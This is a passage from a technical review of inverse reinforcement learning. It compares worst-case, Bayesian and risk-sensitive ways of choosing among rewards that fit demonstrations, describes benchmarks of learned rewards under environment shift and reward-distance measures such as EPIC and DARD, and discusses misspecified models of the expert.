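Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for a particular use. If it is too large, the learner needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee. This is more flexible than the criterion of Skalse and colleagues, which requires all the fitting rewards to lead to the same policy. For example, suppose one candidate reward gives 1 for action $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, while another gives 0.9 for $a_1$ and 1 for $a_2$. The best action differs between the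 two candidates, but an agent that always takes $a_1$ loses at most 0.1. Mixing the two actions equally is worse by Lazzati and Metelli's own formula, since the agent could then lose 0.5, although they suggest it would be better. The best mixture takes $a_1$ about 91 per cent of the time and loses at most about 0.09.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly someone prefers one given policy to another, which is a simpler problem than planning. In their experiment, the difference between the two policies' values ranged from −0.62 to 1.02 across the rewards that fit. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Using an arbitrary reward that fit could have produced an error of up to 1.64.

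Planning under the regret rule is harder. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that finding the worst reward means maximising a convex function, which is generally hard to compute. The rule also needs limits on the size of the reward, because any positive multiple of a fitting reward fits an optimal expert equally well and regret could otherwise grow without bound. Lazzati and Metelli add that nobody knows what bias a particular set of limits introduces.

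### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior probability $P(R)$ for each reward and updates it using the recorded states and actions $D$. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the updated probability, or posterior, is

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^\star(s,a;R)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\beta Q^\star(s,b;R)\right)}.$$

A learner can then choose the policy with the smallest expected regret. In the example, the expected regret is $0.1 \times 8.19 = 0.82$ for the short route and $0.6 \times 0.81 + 0.3 \times 1.71 = 1.00$ for the long one, so the agent drives through X. Because value is linear in the reward, the agent would make the same choice if it planned with the average reward, which is −0.7 for X.

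If the three rewards were equally probable, the decision would reverse, because the average would be −3 and the short route would be worth only 5.4. If the expert is strictly optimal and prefers G in a tie, all three rewards predict the same behaviour from S. Demonstrations from S then can't show which probabilities are right, and the rewards' relative probabilities are the same in the posterior as in the prior.

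Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform prior over reward functions can favour some expert policies over others. For example, suppose an expert will choose a chair and sit in it forever, and there are five chairs in one room and one in another. If the comfort of each chair is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the best chair is in the larger room with probability 5/6. The prior therefore makes the expert more likely to choose the larger room, before any demonstrations are observed.

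They replace it with a prior that gives every deterministic policy the same weight in the training environment. It uses the fact that any reward that makes the expert optimal in every state has the form

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[V(s')\right] - \delta(s,a),$$

where $V$ is the value of each state and $\delta$ is the shortfall from taking action $a$, which is zero for the expert's action. The prior limits the values and shortfalls instead of the rewards themselves, then weights all rewards within those limits equally. Positive and negative values of $V$ cancel in the average, and each non-expert action is left with the same average shortfall. After rescaling, the average reward, or centroid, is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in the states the expert visited. In an unvisited state, any action might have been the expert's, so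 with $|A|$ actions each receives $1/|A|$.

The formula needs only the expert's recordings. If every state in the example has two actions, each action in an unvisited state receives 0.5. The short route from S2 is then worth $0.5 + 0.45 + 8.1 = 9.05$ and the long one 8.65. The agent therefore takes the short route through X, which returns it sooner to G, where the expert's action was recorded. The centroid does not indicate that the reward at X might be −10.

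If the expert is entropy-regularised and visits every state, averaging removes $V$ in the same way and leaves the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, a myopic reward that a behaviour clone could have supplied. In the open house, the cat with $\alpha = 1$ leaves the hall about 59 per cent of the time, so the centroid gives walking a slightly higher reward than resting. In the locked hall, a planner using the centroid would push at the door forever and receive no true reward, while resting would yield 10. The data cover every state, and the error comes entirely from rewards that were equivalent under the training dynamics.

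Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had already found this reward unreliable in new environments. They defend it because it minimises average error when the learner has no further information. But the average depends on a measure chosen for the training environment, and they show that this measure may no longer treat policies equally in a new one. They tested the rule on a ten-by-ten grid where, after training, the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction. The agent tended to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited. That is sensible if the expert cared about the actions, but could be useless if the expert cared about where they led. The simulations did not measure how much true reward this behaviour earns.

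### Between the average and the worst case

A posterior can also give a high-confidence performance bound, which is a loss that the policy stays at or below with a stated probability. In the example, the short route has zero regret with 90 per cent probability, so its 90 per cent bound is zero, while the long route's is 1.71. At 95 per cent, the short route's bound rises to 8.19 and the long route's stays at 1.71. Which route has the lower bound therefore depends on the confidence level. The bound also does not reflect how bad the excluded cases are. If the unlikely value of $x$ were −1,000, the short route's 90 per cent bound would still be zero.

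Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a measure that includes the size of those losses. Their method, BROIL, maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi; R)\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}\left[J(\pi; R)\right].$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of the posterior. For the worst tenth, it is −0.9 for the short route and 7.29 for the long one. At $\lambda = 1$ the rule is the Bayesian average, and lower values make it more cautious. The short route's ordinary average is 7.47, so the agent takes that route only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.98.

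Brown and colleagues report that their method performs better overall than methods that consider only the average or only the worst case. For small environments with known dynamics, the optimisation is a linear program. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics. The user must still supply the posterior over rewards, and Brown and colleagues note that computing one typically requires solving a planning problem repeatedly.

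### Lava that the designer forgot

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to a reward that a person has written by hand. They treat this proxy reward as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer with true reward weights $w^*$ is more likely to write proxy $\tilde w$ if it produces good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\right]\right).$$

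Here $\xi$ is a trajectory that a robot following the proxy might take in training, $\phi(\xi)$ is the total of each feature along that trajectory, and $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. Rewards that would produce the same training behaviour are then equally credible unless their prior probabilities differ, even if the designer wrote down only one of them. One of the paper's approximations is to generate the robot's training behaviour from the proxy and run IRL on it as if it came from an expert.

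Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a robot must reach a target. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test map was 5 per cent lava, which the designer had not considered. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava but could not learn its weight, because any weight produced the same behaviour in training. They sampled rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. The robot avoided the lava, whereas one that took the proxy reward literally might drive through it.

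A harder version removed the lava feature. The robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. A robot using the new method still avoided the lava. Both it and the literal robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot could drive into lava that the classifier had labelled as target. The labels made inference harder for the new method, because the behaviour was planned on the labels but the inferred reward had to be linear in the raw numbers. The method also had to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

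Under the worst-case rule, choosing the worst sampled reward separately at each step worked much better than choosing one for the whole trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this was because they had sampled only a limited number of rewards. Choosing one for the whole trajectory requires a single sampled reward that is pessimistic about every terrain at once.

A worst-case rule based on value also needs a reference point. In the S2 example, if the learner sets the value of the long route to zero under every candidate reward, the short route's lowest score is −8.19, so the agent takes the long route. If the learner sets the short route to zero instead, the long route's lowest score is −1.71, so the agent takes the short one. The two cases differ only in where each candidate's scale starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the average features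 from training to zero, and attribute this to the similarity of their training and test maps. The regret rule avoids the problem because it compares each policy with the best one under the same candidate.

### Avoiding what the data do not cover

Pessimistic offline methods give lower values to options with little data, and they need no list of candidate rewards. According to Lazzati and colleagues, Zhao and co-authors (2023) apply this pessimism to IRL by returning rewards that are, entry by entry, no higher than the true ones. PIRLO instead uses pessimism to decide which rewards belong in the set, and does not lower any reward.

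A simple form of pessimism subtracts a penalty $c$ for each step in an uncovered state. Suppose the learner estimates $x = 0$, and recordings of other drivers cover A and B but not X. The short route is then worth $8.1 - 0.9c$, so the agent switches to the long route once $c$ exceeds 0.9. If A and B are also uncovered, the long route has two penalised steps and the short route has one, so the agent takes the short route however large $c$ is. Pessimism can steer an agent back towards familiar states, but it doesn't identify which of several unfamiliar states is dangerous.

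### When caution costs too much

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot avoids not only lava but also good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". Strict worst-case rules have this weakness because they don't use probabilities. If the chance of $x = -10$ fell from one in ten to one in a million, a learner using either worst-case rule would still favour the long route. Lazzati and Metelli give such caution as a reason to prefer averages, but in their paper on robustness they prefer the worst case because the learner has no probability distribution over rewards.

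The choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the probabilities are well founded. If X might destroy the robot, giving up 1.71 is a small loss by comparison, and a probability taken from a convenient prior is a poor reason to take the risk. If the robot makes many small decisions with recoverable losses, worst-case planning may lose more in total than it saves. Averaging is then reasonable if someone can defend the prior.

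No rule protects against a reward the learner has not considered. If the candidates for $x$ were only 0 and 1, every rule that relies on them would choose the short route, and the learner would lose 8.19 if the true value were −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method cannot be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. For instance, if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, a weighted sum of those values probably could not express what the designer wanted. A wider set of candidates reduces this risk, but a learner using a worst-case rule must then guard against more possible disasters.

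### Asking the expert

A question can remove the need to compromise. Suppose the agent asks which route the expert would take from S2, and so learns whether $x$ is above or below −0.9. With the original probabilities, an agent that uses the answer expects

$$0.1 \times 7.29 + 0.6 \times 8.1 + 0.3 \times 9 = 8.29,$$

compared with 7.47 if it takes the short route without asking. The answer is worth 0.82, the expected regret that it removes, so the agent should ask if the question costs less than that. For a learner worried about the worst case, the answer reduces the largest possible regret from 1.41 to zero.

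The choice of question matters. Asking whether $x$ is 0 or 1 would narrow the feasible set without changing the route, since the short route is better in both cases. Lazzati and Metelli show how to combine demonstrations with other feedback, such as which of two trajectories or policies someone prefers. After each answer, the learner removes the rewards that contradict it and can recompute the worst-case loss to see whether it needs to ask again.

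Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to correcting badly specified rewards, but they did not test this. The agent must ask before it enters X, and it must have a reason to ask. If its only candidates are 0 and 1, the short route is best under both, so the question appears worthless and the agent drives into X without asking.

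## How is a learned reward tested under shift, and what have the tests found?

An experimenter who knows the true reward can check directly whether a learned reward transfers. The usual test is to learn a reward from demonstrations in one environment, freeze it, train a new policy on it in a changed environment, and score that policy with the true reward. The demonstrations normally come from an expert policy that the experimenter trained on the true reward.

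Two other policies help to interpret the score. A policy trained on the true reward in the changed environment shows roughly how well an agent can do there. A policy trained to imitate the expert in the original environment, then run unchanged in the new one, shows whether learning a reward works better than imitation alone.

The test measures regret only approximately, because training rarely finds the best policy for the learned reward. If $\tilde\pi$ is the policy that training actually produces in the changed environment $M'$, its shortfall in true reward is

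$$J_{M'}(\pi_{M'}(R); R) - J_{M'}(\tilde\pi; R) = \mathrm{Regret}_{M'}(\hat R) + \left[J_{M'}(\pi_{M'}(\hat R); R) - J_{M'}(\tilde\pi; R)\right].$$

The term in brackets is the effect of imperfect training. It often increases the loss, but it can be negative when the learned reward is wrong, because a partly trained policy may earn more true reward than one that fully exploits the error.

### What can distort the result

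An experiment in *BC-IRL* (2023) shows that slow training can be mistaken for a bad reward. The agent was a point on a plane with five steps to reach a goal, and four demonstrations approached the goal along the arms of an X. AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, learned a reward that was high along these paths and low everywhere else. The experimenters then trained new policies from starting points that did not overlap with the original ones. After 5 million training steps, AIRL's policy finished at an average distance of 0.53 from the goal (computed as a squared distance). After 15 million steps, the distance was 0.08, close to the 0.04 that the paper's own method reached in under 5 million steps.

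So most of the apparent regret came from stopping training too early. AIRL's reward peaked near the goal but was almost flat at the new starting points, where it gave the policy little guidance. This makes training more expensive, but it is a different fault from a reward whose best policy is wrong. Villin and colleagues avoided the problem of incomplete training in 2026 by using environments small enough for exact planning.

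Retraining can also fail without any shift. In the same experiment, an older method called guided cost learning trained a policy alongside its reward, and that policy reached the goal almost exactly. But a new policy trained on the frozen reward in the same environment finished 2.07 away from the goal. From the new starting points, the distance was 1.60. A likely reason is that a reward learned alongside a policy keeps changing as the policy improves, and its final version may only be useful for correcting a policy that is already good. Retraining from scratch in the original environment is therefore a necessary control, because without it the failure from the new starting points would have looked like an effect of the shift.

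A shift can be too mild to reveal an error in the learned reward. In the bridge example, roadworks that lengthened the crossing from three minutes to four would leave the bridge worth 6 and the tunnel worth 5. A driver would still take the bridge under both the true reward and the learned one, so the regret would be zero. The learned reward would pass this test, but a driver following it would still lose 4 points when the crossing takes nine minutes.

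Tuning on the test environment is another danger. If someone learns twenty rewards with different settings, retrains a policy on each and reports the best true score in the changed environment, they have used the true reward to select the learned one. The designer of a real system would not have the true reward to do this. Choosing the form of the reward raises a similar problem. Fu and colleagues used a state-only reward for transfer and a reward on states and actions for ordinary imitation. They had a theoretical reason for using the state-only reward for transfer, but a user may have to pick one form before knowing how the environment will change. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) used the same settings for both kinds of test.

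Finally, comparisons between learned rewards and copied policies are often unequal. Researchers use the learned reward to train a new policy in the changed environment, but they give the copied policy no training there. If the new policy scores better, the extra training may be part of the reason.

### The altered maze and the disabled ant

The best-known tests with neural-network rewards date from 2017 to 2023 and used simulated bodies and small networks. Their scores are a poor guide to what current methods can do, but they are useful for comparing evaluation on the demonstration distribution with evaluation under shift.

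Fu and colleagues tested learned rewards under two changes. In the first, a point had to get around a wall in a maze to reach a goal, and the gap in the wall moved from the left in training to the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. According to Arnob, this made the disabled joints about 150 times harder to move. The intact ant ran sideways, but the disabled ant had to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

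AIRL was compared with two other adversarial methods. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against a classifier until the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy from the expert. The classifier then gives the same output everywhere, which makes it useless as a reward, so only the policy can be transferred to a new environment. GAN-GCL, a version of guided cost learning, classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

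In the altered maze, only AIRL's state-only reward consistently led to the goal. On the disabled ant, a policy retrained on that reward scored 130.3, about 41 per cent of the 315.5 achieved by a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy scored −58.8 and failed to move forwards. But in a separate imitation test on an ordinary ant, GAIL scored highest at 1,358.7, followed by AIRL with a state-action reward at 1,238.6 and AIRL with a state-only reward at 1,089.3, so an evaluator who had only the imitation scores would have chosen GAIL.

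GAN-GCL also failed on the disabled ant, scoring about −44, but this is weak evidence about transfer because the method had already imitated the expert poorly.

In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) repeated both tests and questioned the state-only restriction. Rewards for walking robots usually include a penalty for large motor forces, which a state-only reward cannot represent. In their tests, an ant trained on AIRL's state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. Their method, EAIRL, lets the reward depend on actions too and uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens to it next. The table gives mean scores over five runs.

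| Method | Imitation on the ordinary ant | Retraining on the disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-action reward | 645.9 | 46.1 |
| EAIRL, state-action reward | 641.1 | 348.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 271.3 | 175.5 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 935.1 | 432.7 |

EAIRL and AIRL with a state-action reward scored almost the same on the ordinary ant, but EAIRL scored more than seven times as much on the disabled one. AIRL's state-only reward did much worse than its state-action reward at imitation, but scored nearly four times as much on the disabled ant. The three rewards ranked in the same order in the altered maze. These are the clearest cases in which in-distribution scores failed to predict which reward would transfer, because all three methods transferred a reward and trained a new policy on it.

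EAIRL's success doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues' theorem about state-only rewards, which assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. But the demonstrations do not explain the success either. EAIRL's classifier combines the reward with a shaping term whose potential $\Phi$ is the empowerment of each state. In a deterministic environment, if training reaches its ideal end point and $\alpha = 1$, the learned reward must therefore be

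$$\hat R(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\Phi(s').$$

This is Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised expert, with empowerment in place of the free function $v$. It equals the true reward up to a constant only if empowerment and the expert's value function differ by a constant. That may be a reasonable guess for an ant, which has more influence over its future and can earn more reward when it is upright and mobile. It would be a poor guess in a maze whose goal is at the end of a narrow corridor, because an agent near the goal has few options but is about to succeed.

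### Why later tests disagreed about the same method

Arnob modified AIRL to use a training algorithm that reuses stored experience. With a state-only reward, this version imitated experts about as well as a leading imitation method, and better on two of four tasks. It solved the altered maze, though its scores varied widely, and failed on the disabled ant.

Arnob suspects that the leg lengths Fu and colleagues chose made their version of the task easier to learn, and suggests that adjusting the body might make the new method work too, but this would fit the test to the method. The body also didn't prevent learning, since the same training algorithm reached a reference score of 1,089 on the disabled ant when it had the true reward.

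Poor exploration was part of the problem in the maze. Arnob started retraining from the old policy, which tried few new actions. With the same learned reward, starting each episode partway along an expert's run raised the scores and made them less variable.

Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) also reused stored experience in *OPIRL*, and tested the method on an ant whose two front legs they had shortened. The table compares scores on this ant with scores from a separate imitation test on an ordinary ant, where each method learned from one demonstration. DAC and OPOLO are imitation methods that produce only a policy, while OPIRL, f-IRL and AIRL produce a reward for retraining.

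| Method | What it carries over | Ordinary ant | Ant with shortened legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPOLO | Policy | 5,604.7 | −47.2 |
| DAC | Policy | 4,742.1 | −39.4 |
| OPIRL | Reward | 4,340.5 | 621.9 |
| f-IRL | Reward | 3,230.3 | 463.1 |
| AIRL | Reward | −44.0 | −9.1 |
| Trained on the true reward | | 4,875.1 | 729.9 |

The method that imitated best scored worst after the change. However, the three methods that carried over a reward kept the same order in both columns. The experiment therefore supports learning a reward instead of copying a policy, but it doesn't show that in-distribution scores rank rewards badly.

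Fu and colleagues, and Qureshi and colleagues, both found that AIRL's state-only reward recovered about 41 per cent of the achievable score on a disabled ant. In Hoshino and colleagues' test it recovered none, but AIRL hadn't learned to run on the ordinary ant either, and they attribute its poor imitation to the limit of a million training steps. Their result therefore can't show whether a reward that works in its original environment still works after a change.

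They also doubled the length of all the ant's legs. OPIRL then scored an average of 2,024, or 37 per cent of the achievable score, with a spread of 1,435 across runs. The scores vary so much that the average is a poor predictor of how a single learned reward will do.

Some papers report transfer without testing the learned reward. *oIRL* (2020) learns a separate reward for each of several sub-policies and aims to make these rewards independent of the dynamics, but its transfer tests run the trained policy unchanged in the new environment. On an ant with one shortened leg, the version with four sub-policies scored 167.1 against AIRL's 134.3. These scores compare the transferred policies, and training a new policy on either frozen reward might have given a higher or lower score.

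### New starting points and goals

The maze and ant tests changed the dynamics. BC-IRL tested the other cause of failure, missing data, by moving the starting points and goals.

The method evaluates a reward by what a policy learns from it. In each round, the policy takes one training step on the current reward. The method then measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's, calculates how a small change to the reward would have altered that policy, and adjusts the reward to bring the actions closer. In the point task, this produced a bowl-shaped reward around the goal, which guided the policy from every direction. AIRL's X-shaped reward fitted the four demonstrations almost as well, so the difference in shape came from the methods rather than the demonstrations.

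In a harder task, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. The 100 demonstrations used targets inside a 20-centimetre cube. Policies retrained on targets from the same cube succeeded 100 per cent of the time with BC-IRL's reward and 96 per cent with AIRL's. The experimenters then enlarged the cube. The second column of the table is calculated from the volumes of the cubes, and the others give success rates.

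| Side of the test cube | Targets also possible in training | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | AIRL policy, unchanged | Cloned policy, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 51% | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 13% | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 5% | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

The smallest change was unlikely to separate the two rewards, since about half its targets were already possible in training. Had the test stopped at 40 centimetres, both rewards would have appeared to transfer well and to be far better than copied policies. At 55 centimetres, AIRL's reward did no better than AIRL's own policy or a behaviour clone, even with new training. Results were similar when the experimenters excluded the training region from the tests, with 78 per cent for BC-IRL and 34 per cent for AIRL on the widest range.

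Slow training may explain part of AIRL's failure here, as it did in the point task. The comparison also uses only three training runs per method, and BC-IRL's success rate on the widest range varied by 16 percentage points across its runs.

A second robot had three fingers that each had to reach a target. When the experimenters multiplied the random variation in the starting position by five, the final distance from the target stayed at about 0.006 for BC-IRL and 0.012 for AIRL. Widening the range of tests therefore doesn't always make them harder. These tests show that BC-IRL was more accurate, but not at what point either reward would fail.

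### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Retraining is slow, and its result depends on the training algorithm. The alternative is to compare the learned reward directly with the true one, ignoring differences that don't change which policy is optimal. Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure for this, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020).

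EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from one distribution, and $A$ is an action drawn from another. The added terms cancel any shaping. If shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, the first term in the brackets contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the second contributes $\Phi(s)$. The average potentials that remain also cancel, because $S$ and $S'$ have the same distribution.

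EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for perfect positive correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Adding a constant to either canonical reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the correlation and therefore the distance unchanged. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) points out that the last term of the canonical form can therefore be left out, since it is the same for every transition.

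The table illustrates this with the cat's rewards. It compares the true reward, the shaped reward and the third reward, which fitted an optimal cat's behavior perfectly but rated pacing above resting in the hall. The comparison uses a discount factor of 0.9 and draws each room with equal probability.

| The cat's step | True reward, canonical form | Shaped reward, canonical form | Third reward, canonical form |
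|---|---|---|---|
| Rest in the hall | 0.275 | 0.275 | −0.95 |
| Walk from hall to kitchen | −0.275 | −0.275 | 0.95 |
| Rest in the kitchen | 1.225 | 1.225 | 0.95 |
| Walk from kitchen to hall | −1.225 | −1.225 | −0.95 |

The true and shaped rewards have identical canonical forms, so EPIC puts them at distance zero, which is right for the open house. When the actions lead elsewhere, whether that distance is still right depends on how the reward is stored. If the shaped reward is a function of both the current and the next room, its shaping terms cancel under any dynamics. If it is a fixed number for each action, a cat that pushes at a locked door still collects the shaped reward of 13 for "walking", and would therefore push there forever instead of resting. An evaluator must therefore compare the rewards in the form the agent will use.

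*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the EPIC distance limits the regret of optimal policies. It also reports that the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted the true return of retrained policies, even in unseen environments. *STARC* (2023), however, proves that no EPIC-like measure guarantees that a small distance means a small loss relative to the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

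Like regret, the distance to the true reward can be computed only in benchmarks. But EPIC is a pseudometric, so it obeys the usual rules of distance, including the triangle inequality, except that two different rewards can be at distance zero. If two learned rewards are 0.6 apart, at least one of them must therefore be 0.3 or more from the true reward, even if the true reward is unknown. A small distance between them is less informative, because both could share the same mistake.

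### Which transitions to compare

The EPIC distance between two rewards depends on which transitions are compared. If all four of the cat's steps count equally, the distance between the true reward and the third one is about 0.48. It falls to 0 if only steps from the kitchen count, because the two canonical rewards are perfectly correlated there, and rises to 1 if only steps from the hall count, because they are perfectly negatively correlated there.

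An evaluator who sampled only the kitchen would therefore conclude that the third reward was as good as the true one, but a cat following it in the locked hall would push at the door forever. Demonstrations are an already available source of transitions, but they over-represent the places where the expert spent its time. To predict behaviour after a shift, a comparison needs transitions that the agent will meet then.

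The distribution used for the canonical form also matters. EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it evaluates the reward on steps that cannot happen, such as a car leaving one town and arriving in another a tenth of a second later. This may do no harm when the reward is written as a formula. But a neural network has not been trained on such steps, and its arbitrary outputs for them affect the canonical value of every real step.

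Wulfe and colleagues dealt with this in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). Their measure, DARD, uses the dynamics to choose the states in the canonical form:

$$C_P(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\right],$$

where $S'$ is now a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. Shaping cancels as before. The first two terms in the brackets involve only possible steps. The last may still involve an impossible one, from $S'$ to $S''$, but both states are close to the transition in question. The network therefore has to judge fewer inputs that are unlike its training data.

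DARD needs a model of the dynamics and assumes that they will change little at deployment. Suppose a learned reward is correct for every journey possible today but very wrong for crossing a river where there is no bridge. DARD largely excludes that error, which is reasonable unless someone builds a bridge. EPIC can include the error, and would then help evaluators notice the problem. The choice between the measures depends on whether steps that are impossible now could become possible at deployment.

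The two measures also treat noise in the dynamics differently from a regret test. In the cup-pushing example, the reward for upright cups and the reward for fallen ones have the same average under the training dynamics, so regret is zero. EPIC compares rewards outcome by outcome and can detect that the two are opposed if the sample includes some falls. A sample with few transitions may not include any. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses how to compare rewards in such conditions.

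### Rewards inferred from language models

IRL can also treat a language model as the expert and infer a reward from the text it produces. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Each action appends its token to the text, so the dynamics are known and a new prompt changes only the start state.

Potential shaping is therefore harmless when someone retrains a model on new prompts, as long as the discount factor stays the same and finished texts have a potential of zero. The danger comes from behaviour missing from the demonstrations. Suppose the expert is a model trained never to insult anyone, and none of its recorded outputs contains an insult or a swear word. A reward that penalises insults fits these outputs, and so does one that penalises only swearing. The two may score equally well on further outputs from the same model, but a model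 retrained on the second could write insults without swearing.

The dynamics can change once the model converses with people or operates other software, because the next state includes their replies. A reward learned from conversations with patient users might lead to different behaviour with impatient ones.

Predicting held-out outputs, or classifying held-out texts as acceptable or unacceptable, is an in-distribution test if the prompts resemble those used for learning. Classifying texts on unfamiliar topics tests the reward under some shift, but misses errors that appear only in text optimized for high reward. The full protocol would freeze the inferred reward, train a new model on it with unfamiliar prompts, and score that model's outputs with the true reward. The experimenter has to know the reward used to train the expert, and has to train the new model enough to expose outputs that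 the inferred reward scores too highly.

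## Is ambiguity the main cause of failure after a shift?

Most of the analysis so far assumed that the learner has the right model of the expert, so that the true reward is always among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. If the model is misspecified, the true reward may not fit, and more data can make the learner more confident in a wrong one. Misspecification cannot explain every failure, because ambiguity can cause failure even when the model is exactly right. In most of the benchmarks described above, however, the expert was a program that optimised the true reward, so misspecification had little opportunity to affect the results. People forget things, put off work and act on false beliefs, so with human demonstrations misspecification may be a larger problem than ambiguity.

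### Predicting behaviour with the wrong reward

Steinhardt and Evans make this diagnosis in a 2017 post, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who knows about the goal could predict all 100, but would get only 98 right after two small mistakes about the plan, such as expecting work on two days when the person rests. Choosing between the observers by accuracy then selects the wrong reward. If a shortcut to the goal later appears, an agent following that reward will keep doing the boring task.

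A finer score, such as held-out likelihood, might rank the observer who knows about the goal higher, because the way people work often reveals what the work is for. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable but offer a precedent from language modelling. Models that predicted each word from the few before it had outperformed models built on grammatical structure, because the structure mattered only in uncommon sentences. A truer model can therefore score worse on prediction, though the precedent doesn't show how often this happens in IRL.

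In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. She loses 1 point for writing it, gains $R$ for finishing it, and loses a tiny amount for each day of delay. A fully rational agent would write the paper on the first day if $R$ were clearly above 1, and otherwise would never write it. Alice instead waits until the last day.

Hyperbolic discounting would explain this. Under one common form, a loss or reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its size. Suppose $k = 1$, $R = 5$, and the reward arrives the day after the deadline. Alice loses 1 point by writing today, but writing tomorrow seems to lose her only half a point, so she postpones it every day. On the last day she can't postpone it any more, and she writes because the reward counts for 2.5 points.

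Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's choices. The first assumed that she was optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability to $R$ being below 1. When she wrote the paper, the best explanation under this model was that her choices were very noisy, and the estimate of $R$ returned to roughly where it had started. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never gave a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

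The first model predicted Alice's behaviour well until day six, but its error would matter to an assistant that could write the paper for her with the same 1-point penalty. If the assistant acted on day six with an estimate of 0.5 for $R$, it would leave the paper unwritten, and she could lose 4 points.

Unobserved beliefs cause similar errors. In another of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that the person likes walks.

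### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong a model of the expert can be before it corrupts the learned reward. They assume that the learner has unlimited data but fits a different model of behavior from the one the expert follows. They consider the learner's model robust to this error if the learned reward always has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order. Both standards apply to the training environment, before any shift.

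The optimality model tolerates no error under either standard (their Theorem 58). A learner using it treats the expert's actions as exactly the optimal ones. If they are not, the learned reward makes the wrong actions optimal.

The two noisy models, Boltzmann and entropy-regularised, do slightly better. They preserve the ranking of policies if the learner is wrong only about how noisy the expert is (the value of $\beta$ or $\alpha$), because that mistake only rescales the learned reward (Theorems 57 and 59). Any other kind of error changes the ranking for at least some true rewards.

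Theorem 56 shows that the Boltzmann model tolerates much more misspecification if only the optimal policies matter. The expert must take every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often, but the exact frequencies are irrelevant. The learned reward therefore still gives the right optimal policy if a driver takes the better route 60 per cent of the time, but not if a bias makes the driver usually take the worse one.

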